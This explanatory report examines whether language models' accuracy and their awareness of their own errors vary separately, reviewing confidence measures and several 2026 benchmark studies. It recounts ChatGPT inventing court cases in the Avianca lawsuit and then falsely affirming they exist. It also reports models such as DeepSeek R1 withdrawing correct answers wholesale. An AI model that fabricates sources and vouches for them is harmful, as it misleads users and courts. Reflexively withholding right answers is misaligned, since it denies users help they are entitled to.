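# Dissociations between getting answers right and knowing when one is wrong in language models

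## Answering correctly, resisting distraction and noticing errors

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make mistakes, and users often cannot check every answer. It therefore matters whether a model's own output indicates which answers are wrong. A model can be good at answering questions and poor at indicating its errors, or the reverse. Its ability to ignore misleading material in a question can differ from both. Psychologists call it a dissociation when two abilities vary separately.

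In an early, well-documented case, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer and then wrongly confirmed it. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for court decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. The judge, Castel (2023), found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that ChatGPT had invented several, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which had a docket number and a panel of real judges. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that two legal databases carried it. The clerk of the court that had supposedly issued the decision confirmed that it was not authentic. Models have improved much since then, but invented citations still reach courts. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers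 Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) describes a federal judge penalizing two lawyers over at least eight of them.

The exchange about *Varghese* does not reveal why the check failed. Perhaps nothing inside the model distinguished the invented case from real ones. Perhaps something did, and the reply failed to reflect it. Schwartz's prompts may also have played a part, since requests such as "show me more cases" took for granted that there were cases to show. To separate these possibilities, researchers need tests that measure one ability at a time:

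- Task accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. To test it, ask a hundred questions with known answers and count the right ones.
- Distractor resistance is how little that share falls when the prompt also contains distractors, meaning material that does not help with the task and may pull the model towards a wrong answer. To test it, ask the same questions with an irrelevant paragraph added to each and compare the two scores.
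- Error awareness is how well a model's confidence, reports or choices separate its wrong answers from its right ones. To test it, ask after each answer whether the model keeps or withdraws it, and compare how often it withdraws wrong answers and right ones.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model notices its own errors. In an invented example, two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and each then withdraws 20 answers. The first withdraws 16 of its 20 wrong answers and 4 of its 80 right ones, so 76 of the 80 answers it keeps (95%) are right. The second withdraws 4 wrong answers and 16 right ones, a fifth of each, so the answers it keeps are still only 80% right. The models are equally accurate and equally cautious, but only the first model's withdrawals help a user tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

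Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also separate resisting distraction from noticing errors in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which presents Google DeepMind's taxonomy of abilities for testing AI systems. They place the first under attention and the second under metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. They define each ability by what a system can do, whatever the mechanism. This report uses "error awareness" in the same limited sense, without implying conscious experience. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found that researchers use "metacognition" loosely, for anything from judging one's own competence to simply revising a draft. They also list studies that reach opposing conclusions about whether models have it.

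### How a model answers, and how to obtain its confidence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training is everything after that, including training on example answers to instructions and on problems that need reasoning, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which favours answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) has students build a small chatbot in this order, pretraining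 it first and fine-tuning it on examples later. Post-training can change a model's confidence as well as its answers.

Some models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are ordinary tokens, and all of them are in the model's input when it generates its final answer. An early mistake can therefore affect the answer, and so can a correction.

Researchers obtain a model's confidence in three main ways. One is to use the probability the model assigns to its answer. If a model asked for the capital of Australia puts 0.7 on "Canberra" and 0.2 on "Sydney", its confidence in Canberra is 0.7. This takes no extra computation, but it requires access to the probabilities, which companies often withhold for their closed models. The probability also applies to a particular wording, so a model that divides its probability between "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" looks less confident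 than it is.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number, such as a percentage or a rating from 1 to 5. Anyone can do this with any chatbot, but the number is itself generated text and may not match the probability the model assigns to its answer.

The remaining way is to offer a choice between keeping an answer and withdrawing it, or between betting on it and declining. Fleming and Dolan (2012) explain in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* that psychologists use bets because people have little incentive to report their true confidence on a rating scale and animals cannot follow the instructions for one, whereas a wager penalises misjudgement. A language model has no money to lose, so the method is useful for models mostly because the choice resembles the one that matters in use, whether to give an answer or withhold it.

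In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) tested 20 models on 524 items, such as which is larger, 0.000999 or 0.00100. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was correct. Six items in a task about invented words were deliberate traps, and 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong while keeping, and betting on, every answer. Cacioli's scores imply that the three exceptions were DeepSeek R1 and two Gemini models. The 17 therefore include all eight models that, averaged over the main tasks, withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones. Six items is a small sample, but the results suggest that a model can flag many of its errors and still miss a whole class of them.

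Choices to keep or withdraw an answer also have a weakness, because they reflect a model's policy on when to withdraw as well as its confidence. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers on the five main tasks, even though every answer was right on four of them. It may have been unsure of everything, or it may have treated "withdraw" as the safe reply. Cacioli accepts that the keep-or-withdraw question may measure response style as much as monitoring.

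### Monitoring and control

The usual framework for these results comes from research on human memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided thinking into two levels. The object level does the task, such as recalling a word. The meta-level holds a simplified model of what the object level is doing, but the object level has no model of the meta-level. Through monitoring, the meta-level receives information about how the task is going, and through control, it starts, continues, changes or stops what the object level is doing.

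Control alone provides no information, so a system needs monitoring as a separate component. Monitoring can also exist without control, as when a spy sees everything but has no power to change it. Even when a person has both, they can work badly together. Nelson and Narens describe an earlier experiment by Nelson and Leonesio in which people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but recalled only 49% on the test. They had used their monitoring to decide when to stop studying, but the monitoring was poor.

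Nelson and Narens's view of self-report also applies well to language models. They treated people as "imperfect measuring devices" of their own mental processes. On this view, researchers should study self-reports as a specialist in optics studies a telescope, to learn where they are accurate and where they distort, rather than trust them as early astronomers trusted whatever the telescope showed. What people say about their own minds is then data that a theory has to explain. Self-reports can matter a great deal even when they are wrong, because people act on them.

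For a language model, the object level is the process that produces the answer, and the meta-level is whatever carries information about whether that answer is right. The same network does both jobs, so the two levels need not be separate parts. The framework is still useful because it divides the path from question to action into steps that can fail separately. The model may answer wrongly, it may form no internal sign of the error, the sign may form but not reach the model's report, or the model may report doubt without changing what it does next.

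Behaviour alone often cannot show whether a model fails to notice its errors or notices them but fails to act on them. In Cacioli's study, five models kept nearly every answer, right or wrong, on every task. Cacioli calls this pattern "consistent with monitoring without control", but a model with no monitoring would also behave this way.

### How psychologists argue from dissociations

Psychologists have long studied the effects of brain damage to find out which abilities depend on the same processes. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. This suggests that the two rely on at least partly different processes, but they could also rely on the same process, with the impaired ability demanding more of it. Similarly, a car with a damaged engine may manage a flat road but fail on a hill, even though the same engine powers it on both.

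A double dissociation answers this objection. It adds a second kind of damage with the opposite effect, impairing only the ability that the first kind spared. A difference in difficulty cannot easily explain both results, because each ability would have to be harder than the other. In an example from Fleming and Dolan's review, damage towards the middle of the frontal lobes impaired people's predictions of whether they would recognise an answer they could not recall, but left intact their confidence in answers they had already given. In other patients, poor confidence judgement was associated mainly with damage towards their sides. Fleming and Dolan conclude that the two kinds of judgement may rely on separate brain systems.

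In the human study closest to this subject, *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) investigated whether brain damage can impair people's judgement of their decisions while sparing the decisions themselves. They tested seven patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain, 11 with damage to the temporal lobe and 19 healthy people. In each of 200 trials, participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds, chose the one with more dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

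People who do better at a task usually judge their own performance better too, so comparing groups of unequal accuracy would have proved little. The experimenters therefore adjusted the difficulty for each person. Two correct answers in a row shrank the difference between the circles by one dot, and each error widened it by one, which held accuracy at about 65% in every group. To reach that accuracy, the patients needed a difference of 3.7 dots, compared with 3.9 for the temporal lobe patients and 3.5 for the healthy group. Because the design equalized accuracy, the evidence that the patients' perception had survived is the similarity of these differences. Average confidence was also similar.

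The groups differed in how well their confidence tracked success from one trial to the next. Fleming and colleagues scored this on a scale where 1 means confidence separates right from wrong decisions as well as the information behind the decisions should allow. The anterior prefrontal patients scored 0.46, the temporal lobe patients 0.84 and the healthy group 0.88. So the anterior prefrontal damage had impaired patients' judgement of their perceptual decisions without measurably affecting the decisions themselves.

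The same patients scored 1.04 on a memory task with the same kind of confidence rating, no worse than the other groups. Fleming and colleagues took this as a sign that judging one's perception and judging one's memory rely on different parts of the brain. They cautioned that they had only seven patients, that the damage extended beyond the area of interest, and that judging perception might just be harder than judging memory. They called for a double dissociation to rule out this last possibility. Later work in monkeys complicates their interpretation. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, link a prefrontal area to monkeys' judgements of their own memory, and cite two earlier studies that also suggest such a link. The finding that insight into perceptual decisions can be impaired while the decisions themselves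 remain intact does not depend on whether the two kinds of judgement use different brain areas.

### Why the argument is weaker for language models

Lesion studies compare people whose brains are similar apart from the damage, but two language models from different companies can differ in size, architecture, pretraining text, every stage of post-training and how they handle an unusual question format. When one model answers better and the other flags its errors better, any of these differences could be responsible.

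In Cacioli's results, GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, ranked first for accuracy and ninth for how selectively it withdrew wrong answers, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked 13th for accuracy and second for selective withdrawal. Cacioli describes the two rankings as "largely inverted", but the correlation across models was 0.16, which is close to no relation. Even a real inversion could have several causes. Accuracy and monitoring might conflict in the strongest models, or post-training might raise accuracy while weakening the link between confidence and correctness. Model families might also respond differently to the question format for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Cacioli acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Burnell and colleagues warn more generally that quirks of a test's format can inflate or depress scores, and recommend testing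 each ability in several formats.

A ceiling effect on one test can also look like a dissociation. If two models both score 99% on easy questions but differ widely in error awareness, awareness may seem to vary while accuracy doesn't. Harder questions might show that their accuracy differs just as widely.

A second problem is that high scores leave few errors for testing error awareness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.7% on Cacioli's 88-item task that included comparisons of numbers, with only two wrong answers. The reported gap between its withdrawal rates for wrong and right answers was 93 percentage points, which is consistent with Sonnet withdrawing both wrong answers and six of the 86 right ones. If it had kept one of the wrong answers, the gap would have been 43 points. If the five main tasks count equally, this gap accounts for nearly half of the average that ranked Sonnet first in the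 study for selective withdrawal. Claude Opus 4.6 got all 88 items right, so the task cannot measure its error awareness.

Comparisons within a single model avoid some of this. Researchers can ask a model the same question with and without a distractor, test it before and after a stage of training, or alter only one internal signal. They can also repeat the test thousands of times, far more than a patient could tolerate. The closest thing to a double dissociation would be one change that shifts error awareness but not accuracy, and another that shifts accuracy but not error awareness. Even then, a stage of training is an imprecise way to make such a change, because it can alter a model's knowledge, its style of reply and its willingness to withdraw an answer all at once.

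## How error awareness is measured separately from accuracy

A model's confidence is poorly calibrated when its overall level is too high or too low for the model's accuracy. Confidence can also be the same for right and wrong answers, which is a failure of discrimination. Researchers need to score calibration and discrimination separately, because even a perfectly calibrated model may not help a user find its mistakes.

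### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

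Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses two imaginary models to show what calibration error misses. Suppose each answers 100 questions. Model A gets 90 right and reports 90% confidence every time. All its answers fall into one bin, where the gap is |0.90 − 0.90|, so its calibration error is 0. Model B gets 80 right, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The gap is 0.05 in the upper bin, where every answer is right, and 0.60 in the lower bin, where every answer is wrong. Model B's calibration error is therefore 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.16, much worse than Model A's.

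AUROC2, the usual measure of discrimination, ranks the two models in the opposite order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A has 90 × 10 = 900 such pairs, all ties, so it scores 0.5, which is chance level. Model B has 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in every one, so it scores 1.

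AUROC2 is short for "area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic curve". Psychologists call answers type 1 judgements, and judgements about one's own answers type 2. As Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition*, researchers draw the curve by trying every cut-off between high and low confidence and plotting the share of right answers above each one against the share of wrong answers above it. When there are only two levels of confidence, as with the keep-or-withdraw choices in Cacioli's 20-model battery, AUROC2 equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the withdrawal rates for wrong and right answers.

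Model B is more useful for deciding what to check. A user with time to check and correct 20 answers would pick the 20 at 60% confidence and end up with 100 right answers. Model A gives no guidance on which answers to check, so 20 random checks would find two of its ten errors on average, leaving 92 right answers. A user who checks nothing is still better off with Model A, which has ten more right answers before any corrections, but Model B has more from the twelfth check onward.

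Calibration is also easier to repair afterwards than the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With a record of Model B's past answers, anyone could relabel "95%" as 100% and "60%" as 0%, which would remove the calibration error and leave AUROC2 at 1. Training that rewards calibrated numbers aims at a similar correction in the model itself. Model A gives every answer the same number, so relabelling can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) describes a similar case, a weather forecaster who announces the year's average chance of rain every day and is calibrated but useless.

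Poor calibration can still mislead until someone relabels the confidence scores. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the extreme case of someone who reports 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. Discrimination is perfect, but a reader who takes the 99% at face value will trust every error.

### Correcting for the difficulty of the task

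AUROC2 depends on how well the model does the task, though not on its overall level of confidence. Fleming and Lau give the limiting case of a person who guesses at random between two options. Half the guesses are right by luck, so the person cannot know which ones. As the task becomes easier, the evidence behind each decision gets stronger, which also makes errors easier to notice. Two models may therefore differ in AUROC2 only because one is better at the task.

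Psychologists correct for this with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell two kinds of thing apart. Its measure of task performance is d' ("d-prime"). In one of Servajean and Servajean's tasks, a model reads a sentence from which someone may have deleted a "the", and decides whether a word is missing. A hit is a correct report of a deletion, and a false alarm is a report of a deletion in an intact sentence. Then:

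d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A model with an 84% hit rate and a 16% false-alarm rate has a d' of about 1 − (−1) = 2. A model that reports deletions equally often in both kinds of sentence has a d' of 0, no matter how often it reports them.

Meta-d' puts confidence on the same scale as d'. It is the d' that an ideal observer, who uses all the available evidence when rating confidence, would need to produce the same pattern of confidence that the model showed on its right and wrong answers. The ideal ratio of meta-d' to d' is 1. If the model's d' is 2 and its meta-d' is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, which by Fleming and Lau's reading means that 30% of the evidence behind its decisions was lost when it rated its confidence. The patients with anterior prefrontal damage had a ratio of 0.46 for their perceptual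 decisions.

The ratio works fairly well in people. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on large existing datasets. AUROC2 and meta-d' both rose steeply when the same kind of task became easier. The ratio removed most of this dependence but overcorrected slightly, falling a little on easier tasks. It was also unstable when the same people were tested on different days, with a reliability of only 0.42 even with 400 trials a day.

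Servajean and Servajean applied the ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. They gave each model three two-choice tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" was missing. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. With at least 10,000 trials per model and task, the ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence was informative but not ideal.

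Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC2 largely followed d', with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC2 differed between tasks while the ratio did not differ significantly. Mistral on the speech-or-writing task even had a higher ratio but a lower AUROC2 than DeepSeek on the positive-or-negative task, because Mistral's task was harder for it. Researchers who compare a model's error awareness on two tasks by AUROC2 alone may mostly be comparing how hard the tasks are for that model.

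### Measuring error awareness on open questions

The ratio does not work for most questions people ask a chatbot, because they are open-ended. Calculating d' requires two kinds of item and two possible responses, so that a researcher can count hits and false alarms. "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has one right answer and any number of wrong ones, and the model always produces some answer.

If researchers apply the formula to open questions by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of item and confidence as the response, both d' and meta-d' come from the same table, which counts how many right and wrong answers fell at each level of confidence. That leaves no independent measure to compare confidence with, so the ratio comes out near 1 for almost any model. Cacioli made this mistake, later corrected it, and found that the remaining differences between models mostly reflected whether confidence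 was more spread out on right answers or on wrong ones.

The replacement, which Cacioli adapted from Dayan, asks how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right:

information measure = I(correct; confidence) ÷ H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy of correctness, or the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before the confidence is known. It is 1 bit when half the answers are right and 0 when all are right or all are wrong. The mutual information, I(correct; confidence), is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. Model A starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty and its constant 90% confidence removes none of it, so it scores 0. Model B starts with 0.72 bits and its confidence removes all of it, so it scores 1.

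Real confidence ratings remove only part of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right. Dayan analyzes data from a person who judged the tilt of a faint striped pattern and was right on 855 of 998 trials, which gives an entropy of 0.593 bits. The person was right on 415 of 420 high-confidence trials and 440 of 578 low-confidence ones. Knowing the confidence removes 0.094 bits, or 16% of the uncertainty. The same counts give an AUROC2 of 0.73, so the same ratings can look poor on one measure and respectable on the other.

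The information measure doesn't assume bell-curve distributions and works for any kind of question. However, finer confidence scales can raise it, and chance patterns in small samples can look informative. To correct for chance, Cacioli shuffled the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times, measured how much information appeared by accident, and subtracted that. A deeper limit is that dividing by H(correct) adjusts for how many answers are wrong but not for how hard the errors are to spot. Dayan has another version that compares confidence with what task performance should allow, but it needs a d', which brings back the problem with open questions.

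### How test conditions distort the scores

When accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, a model's confidence can agree closely with its correctness even if the model can't tell which of its answers are wrong. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash was right 92.7% of the time and claimed to know the answer to 96.3% of the questions. Its claims matched its correctness on 90.7% of questions, the best agreement of the three commercial models. A model with the same accuracy that claimed to know every answer would have scored 92.7%.

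Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about as accurate as Gemini, at 93.2%, but its claims about whether it knew the answer matched its actual performance on only 81.9% of questions. The published rates imply that Sonnet denied knowing the answer to nearly half of the questions it got wrong, compared with about one in nine for Gemini. Its agreement was lower because it also denied knowing about 16% of the answers it got right, compared with 3% for Gemini. Park and colleagues therefore rely on a type 2 d', which applies the d' formula directly to these claims. On that measure Sonnet scored 0.95 and Gemini 0.68. Fleming and Lau warn that the formula's assumptions rarely hold for judgements about one's own answers, and that a general tendency towards high or low confidence can distort the result. Even so, this ranking of the two models is more believable than the one based on simple agreement.

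An easy set of questions raises AUROC2, as Servajean and Servajean found, and a mixture of easy and hard questions can raise it even when a model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones within either group. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 easy questions right and 35 of 100 hard ones, and reports 90% confidence on every easy question and 50% on every hard one. Its AUROC2 is 0.5 within each group but 0.83 over the whole set, because most of the right answers come from the easy group and most of the wrong ones from the hard group. Recognising hard questions is useful, but a single score over a mixed set does not distinguish that skill from recognising wrong answers.

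A third distortion comes from the confidence scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 in their answers to questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings, which were round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. When Gemini reported 100, it was right 79% of the time, and when GPT-5.2 reported 95, it was right 85% of the time.

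Changing the scale did little to spread out the models' confidence ratings. On a scale from 0 to 73, at least 71% of each model's ratings were still multiples of five. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60 and told the models that 60 meant no confidence, the ratings still clustered near the top. Servajean and Servajean found similar clustering on a five-point scale, where Mistral used essentially two of the points on some tasks.

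When a model's confidence scores cluster in a narrow range, its calibration error depends on how researchers bin them. On general knowledge questions, the same GPT-5.2 replies gave a calibration error of 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers.

Dai and Wang recommend a confidence scale from 0 to 20, on which every model they tested had a higher meta-d'/d' ratio than on the usual 0 to 100. The evidence for this recommendation is weak. They calculated both d' and meta-d' from the confidence reports, so the ratio has the same fault as it does on open questions. The apparent gain in calibration also nearly vanishes when each bin holds the same number of answers, with GPT-5.2's calibration error falling only from 0.051 to 0.048.

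Some of Dai and Wang's figures are also hard to reconcile. Gemini reported 100 confidence on 68% of its answers, and those answers were barely more accurate than its answers as a whole. Because so many right and wrong answers had the same rating, its AUROC2 could not exceed about 0.65 on any of the three question sets, even if its other confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers perfectly, yet Dai and Wang report an average of 0.79. Other studies have also found that ratings cluster at the top of the scale, but the scores for confidence quality need checking.

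### Four models, 224,000 answers and a change of measure

Cacioli's own study shows how much a conclusion can depend on these choices. It tested four small open models: Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Meta's Llama-3-8B in two forms, a base model with only pretraining and an "instruct" model that also had post-training. Each model answered 5,000 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, for a total of 224,000 answers. The study measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which avoids the crowding that occurs when models state their confidence as a number.

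The first version of the paper used meta-d'/d'. Mistral had the lowest ratio, and Cacioli concluded that its confidence was the least efficient of the four. The second version, dated 15 July 2026, withdrew the ratio as unsuitable for open questions and replaced it with the information measure, which turned the result around. These are the figures for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC2 | meta-d'/d' (first version) | Information measure (second version) |
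|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 0.747 | 1.048 | 0.143 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 0.831 | 0.983 | 0.276 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 0.839 | 1.048 | 0.292 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 0.855 | 0.852 | 0.328 |

The reversal was sharpest for Gemma on geography. Its ratio of 1.508 in the first version was the highest for any model on any subject, while its information score of 0.065 in the second was the lowest.

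In the second version, the four models' ranking by accuracy on TriviaQA was the exact reverse of their ranking by error awareness, a rank correlation of −1.00. Cacioli was cautious about treating this as a dissociation. Two unrelated rankings of four models would be exact opposites by chance one time in 24, and the order here depended on Mistral and the base Llama, whose accuracies differed by only a handful of answers in 5,000. A simpler explanation was that weak models make many crude errors with low confidence, which are easy to detect, while the errors that remain in stronger models are near misses on which high confidence was reasonable. Better models would then score worse on error awareness even if they monitored their answers equally well. Dividing by H(correct) could not correct for this, because the four models' entropies were within 2.4% of each other and the information measure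 ranked them exactly as AUROC2 did.

The two Llama models are more closely matched because they share their pretraining. On TriviaQA, the instruct model was 11.5 percentage points more accurate than the base model, but its information score was slightly lower (0.276 against 0.292), a difference within the margin of error. On Natural Questions, the instruct model had the higher information score (0.192 against 0.140). The largest gap by subject on TriviaQA was in science and technology, where the base model scored 0.240 and the instruct model 0.162. The first version also found a gap there and suggested that RLHF might harm error awareness in technical subjects. Overall, post-training did not consistently raise or lower the information score in these results.

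The pattern may also come from how the answers were scored. Cacioli's automatic scorer accepted an answer if it matched an entry on a list or was at least 85% similar to one. A rule like this can reject a right answer because of its wording. For example, "It is Canberra" is only 73% similar to "Canberra".

Grading mistakes can create a false relation between accuracy and error awareness. Marking a right answer wrong always lowers measured accuracy. If the model was confident in the answer, measured error awareness falls too, because the answer looks like a confident error. But if the answer was worded unusually, its token probabilities may have been low, and the model then appears to have detected an error. A wordy model could therefore seem both less accurate and more aware of its errors than it is.

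On Natural Questions, the instruct Llama had both higher accuracy and a higher information score than the base Llama, so the two rankings were not exactly opposite. Cacioli presents the inverse relation only as an observed one, which the difficulty of the remaining errors might explain. The study therefore neither establishes nor rules out that more accurate models are less aware of their errors.

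Other findings held under the new measure. Like the ratio, the information measure varied by subject, and it was highest on arts and literature for all four models. The second version also found that the models differed in whether their confidence was more spread out on right or wrong answers, a difference that calibration error does not capture.

The information measure also roughly tracks how much accuracy a model gains by abstaining when its confidence is low. This link gives the measure a practical meaning, though some agreement was likely because both quantities come from the same confidence values and answers. Keeping only the more confident half of its answers raised Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA by 28 points, from 43% to 71%. The gain was about 25 points for each Llama model and 17 for Gemma, which went from 60% to 77%. Gemma started 17 points ahead of Mistral and finished less than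 7 ahead, so Mistral's confidence was more helpful, although Gemma still gave the user more right answers. The first version had wrongly taken Gemma's higher final accuracy as a sign of better confidence.

The temperature result is the study's strongest evidence of a dissociation because it compares each model with itself. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, accuracy shifted but the information measure stayed stable, so randomness changed how often a model was right without noticeably changing how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A double dissociation would also need a change that affects error awareness but not accuracy. Changing the confidence scale, as Dai and Wang did, comes close, since accuracy held steady while the scores for confidence changed. But a new scale may change only how a model expresses its confidence, and their scores have the faults described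 above.

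## Whether more accurate models know better when they are wrong

Across the 20 models tested with Cacioli's battery, accuracy had almost no relation to how selectively a model withdrew wrong answers. A new model that makes fewer mistakes than an old one may therefore be no better at recognising the mistakes it still makes. In tests from late 2026, the newest models also differed enormously in how often they declined to answer, although a model can decline often without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

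### The battery's tasks and response profiles

The 524 items form six tasks. In 98 of them the model learns categories of invented words, in 90 it judges claims and its own knowledge, in 116 it interprets social situations such as false beliefs and irony, in 60 it deals with competing information, and in 88 it compares magnitudes or switches between rules. In the remaining 72 it can ask for a hint before answering. For the first five tasks, Cacioli calculated a withdrawal gap:

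withdrawal gap = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

A model that treats right and wrong answers alike has a gap of 0, whether it keeps everything or withdraws everything. Cacioli described three profiles:

- Blanket confidence means keeping at least 95% of answers. Four Gemini models and Qwen 80B Think did this.
- Blanket withdrawal means keeping at most 10%. Only DeepSeek R1 did this.
- Selective sensitivity means a gap of at least 15 points. Eight models averaged this much, from Gemma 3 12B at 21.0 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 39.4.

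The other six models fit none of the profiles on average, and GLM-5 missed the third by 0.4 points. Moving the cut-offs by five points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models, so the profiles are convenient descriptions and probably not distinct kinds of model.

### Are the rankings inverted?

Cacioli ranked 19 models, leaving out R1, and listed the ranks of 12:

| Model | Accuracy rank | Rank by gap | Average withdrawal gap (points) |
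|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | 9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 19 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 1 | 39.4 |
| Qwen Coder 480B | 10 | 3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 235B | 11 | 6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen 80B Instruct | 12 | 4 | 29.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 2 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14 | 7 | 23.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 | 8 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 17 | 5.1 |

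GLM-5 and Haiku fit Cacioli's description of the rankings as "largely inverted", but GPT-5.4 was fairly high in both rankings and GPT-5.4 nano was near the bottom of both. The rank correlation among these 12 models is −0.19, compared with −1 for fully inverted rankings. For all 19 models, it must be between −0.27 and 0.04, whatever order the seven unlisted models are in.

Cacioli's correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and the size of the gap comes from only 20 models, so it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The battery therefore gives no good evidence that more accurate models are worse at flagging errors, and they could be moderately better.

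Ranks also make small differences look large. On the four tasks that Cacioli scored by plain accuracy, GLM-5 averaged about 95% and Haiku about 91%, yet GLM-5 ranks 12 places higher.

The gaps are calculated from few errors. GLM-5 got 111 of the 116 social items right, and its 59.1-point gap on that task matches withdrawing three of its five wrong answers and one of its right ones. Withdrawing one more wrong answer would have raised its average gap across the five tasks from 14.6 to 18.6 points and moved it into the selective group. Cacioli ran each item only once per model, so it is unknown how often GLM-5 would repeat these choices. Twelve of the 20 models changed profile between tasks, and Cacioli accepts that noise may partly explain these changes.

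Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Cacioli reports a gap near zero on every task for the five models with blanket confidence, but three of them, all Gemini models, must average between 5.1 and 14.6 points to fall in the unlisted ranks from 10th to 16th.

The six trap items in the invented-word task made the comparison harder for the most accurate models, because the errors these models still made were harder to detect. GLM-5 scored 92 out of 98, and its only errors were the six traps. It kept all six wrong answers, so its gap could not have been above zero, however good it might be at detecting ordinary mistakes. Haiku made 13 errors on the same task, at least seven of them outside the traps, so it had easier errors to detect.

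The earlier four-model study, which Cacioli cites as independent support for an inversion, included too few models to establish a pattern, and a later correction withdrew one of the two measures used in its comparison.

### Reasoning models and the habit of keeping every answer

Two versions of the same 80-billion-parameter Qwen model allow a closer comparison. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Think version reasons at length first. Think ranked fourth for accuracy and Instruct 12th, but Think's average withdrawal gap was 1.5 points, compared with 29.5 for Instruct. Because the two versions share a size and model family, they are the battery's best evidence that accuracy can rise while selective withdrawal nearly disappears.

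DeepSeek's V3.2, without extended reasoning, kept 97.8% of its answers on the task about claims and its own knowledge, while DeepSeek's R1 withdrew nearly all of its answers, including correct ones. Cacioli suggests that R1's long reasoning raises enough doubts to make it withdraw answers by default. But Qwen Think also reasons at length, and it kept almost all of its answers. R1 made no errors on four of the five tasks, so those tasks could not show whether it withdraws wrong answers more readily than right ones.

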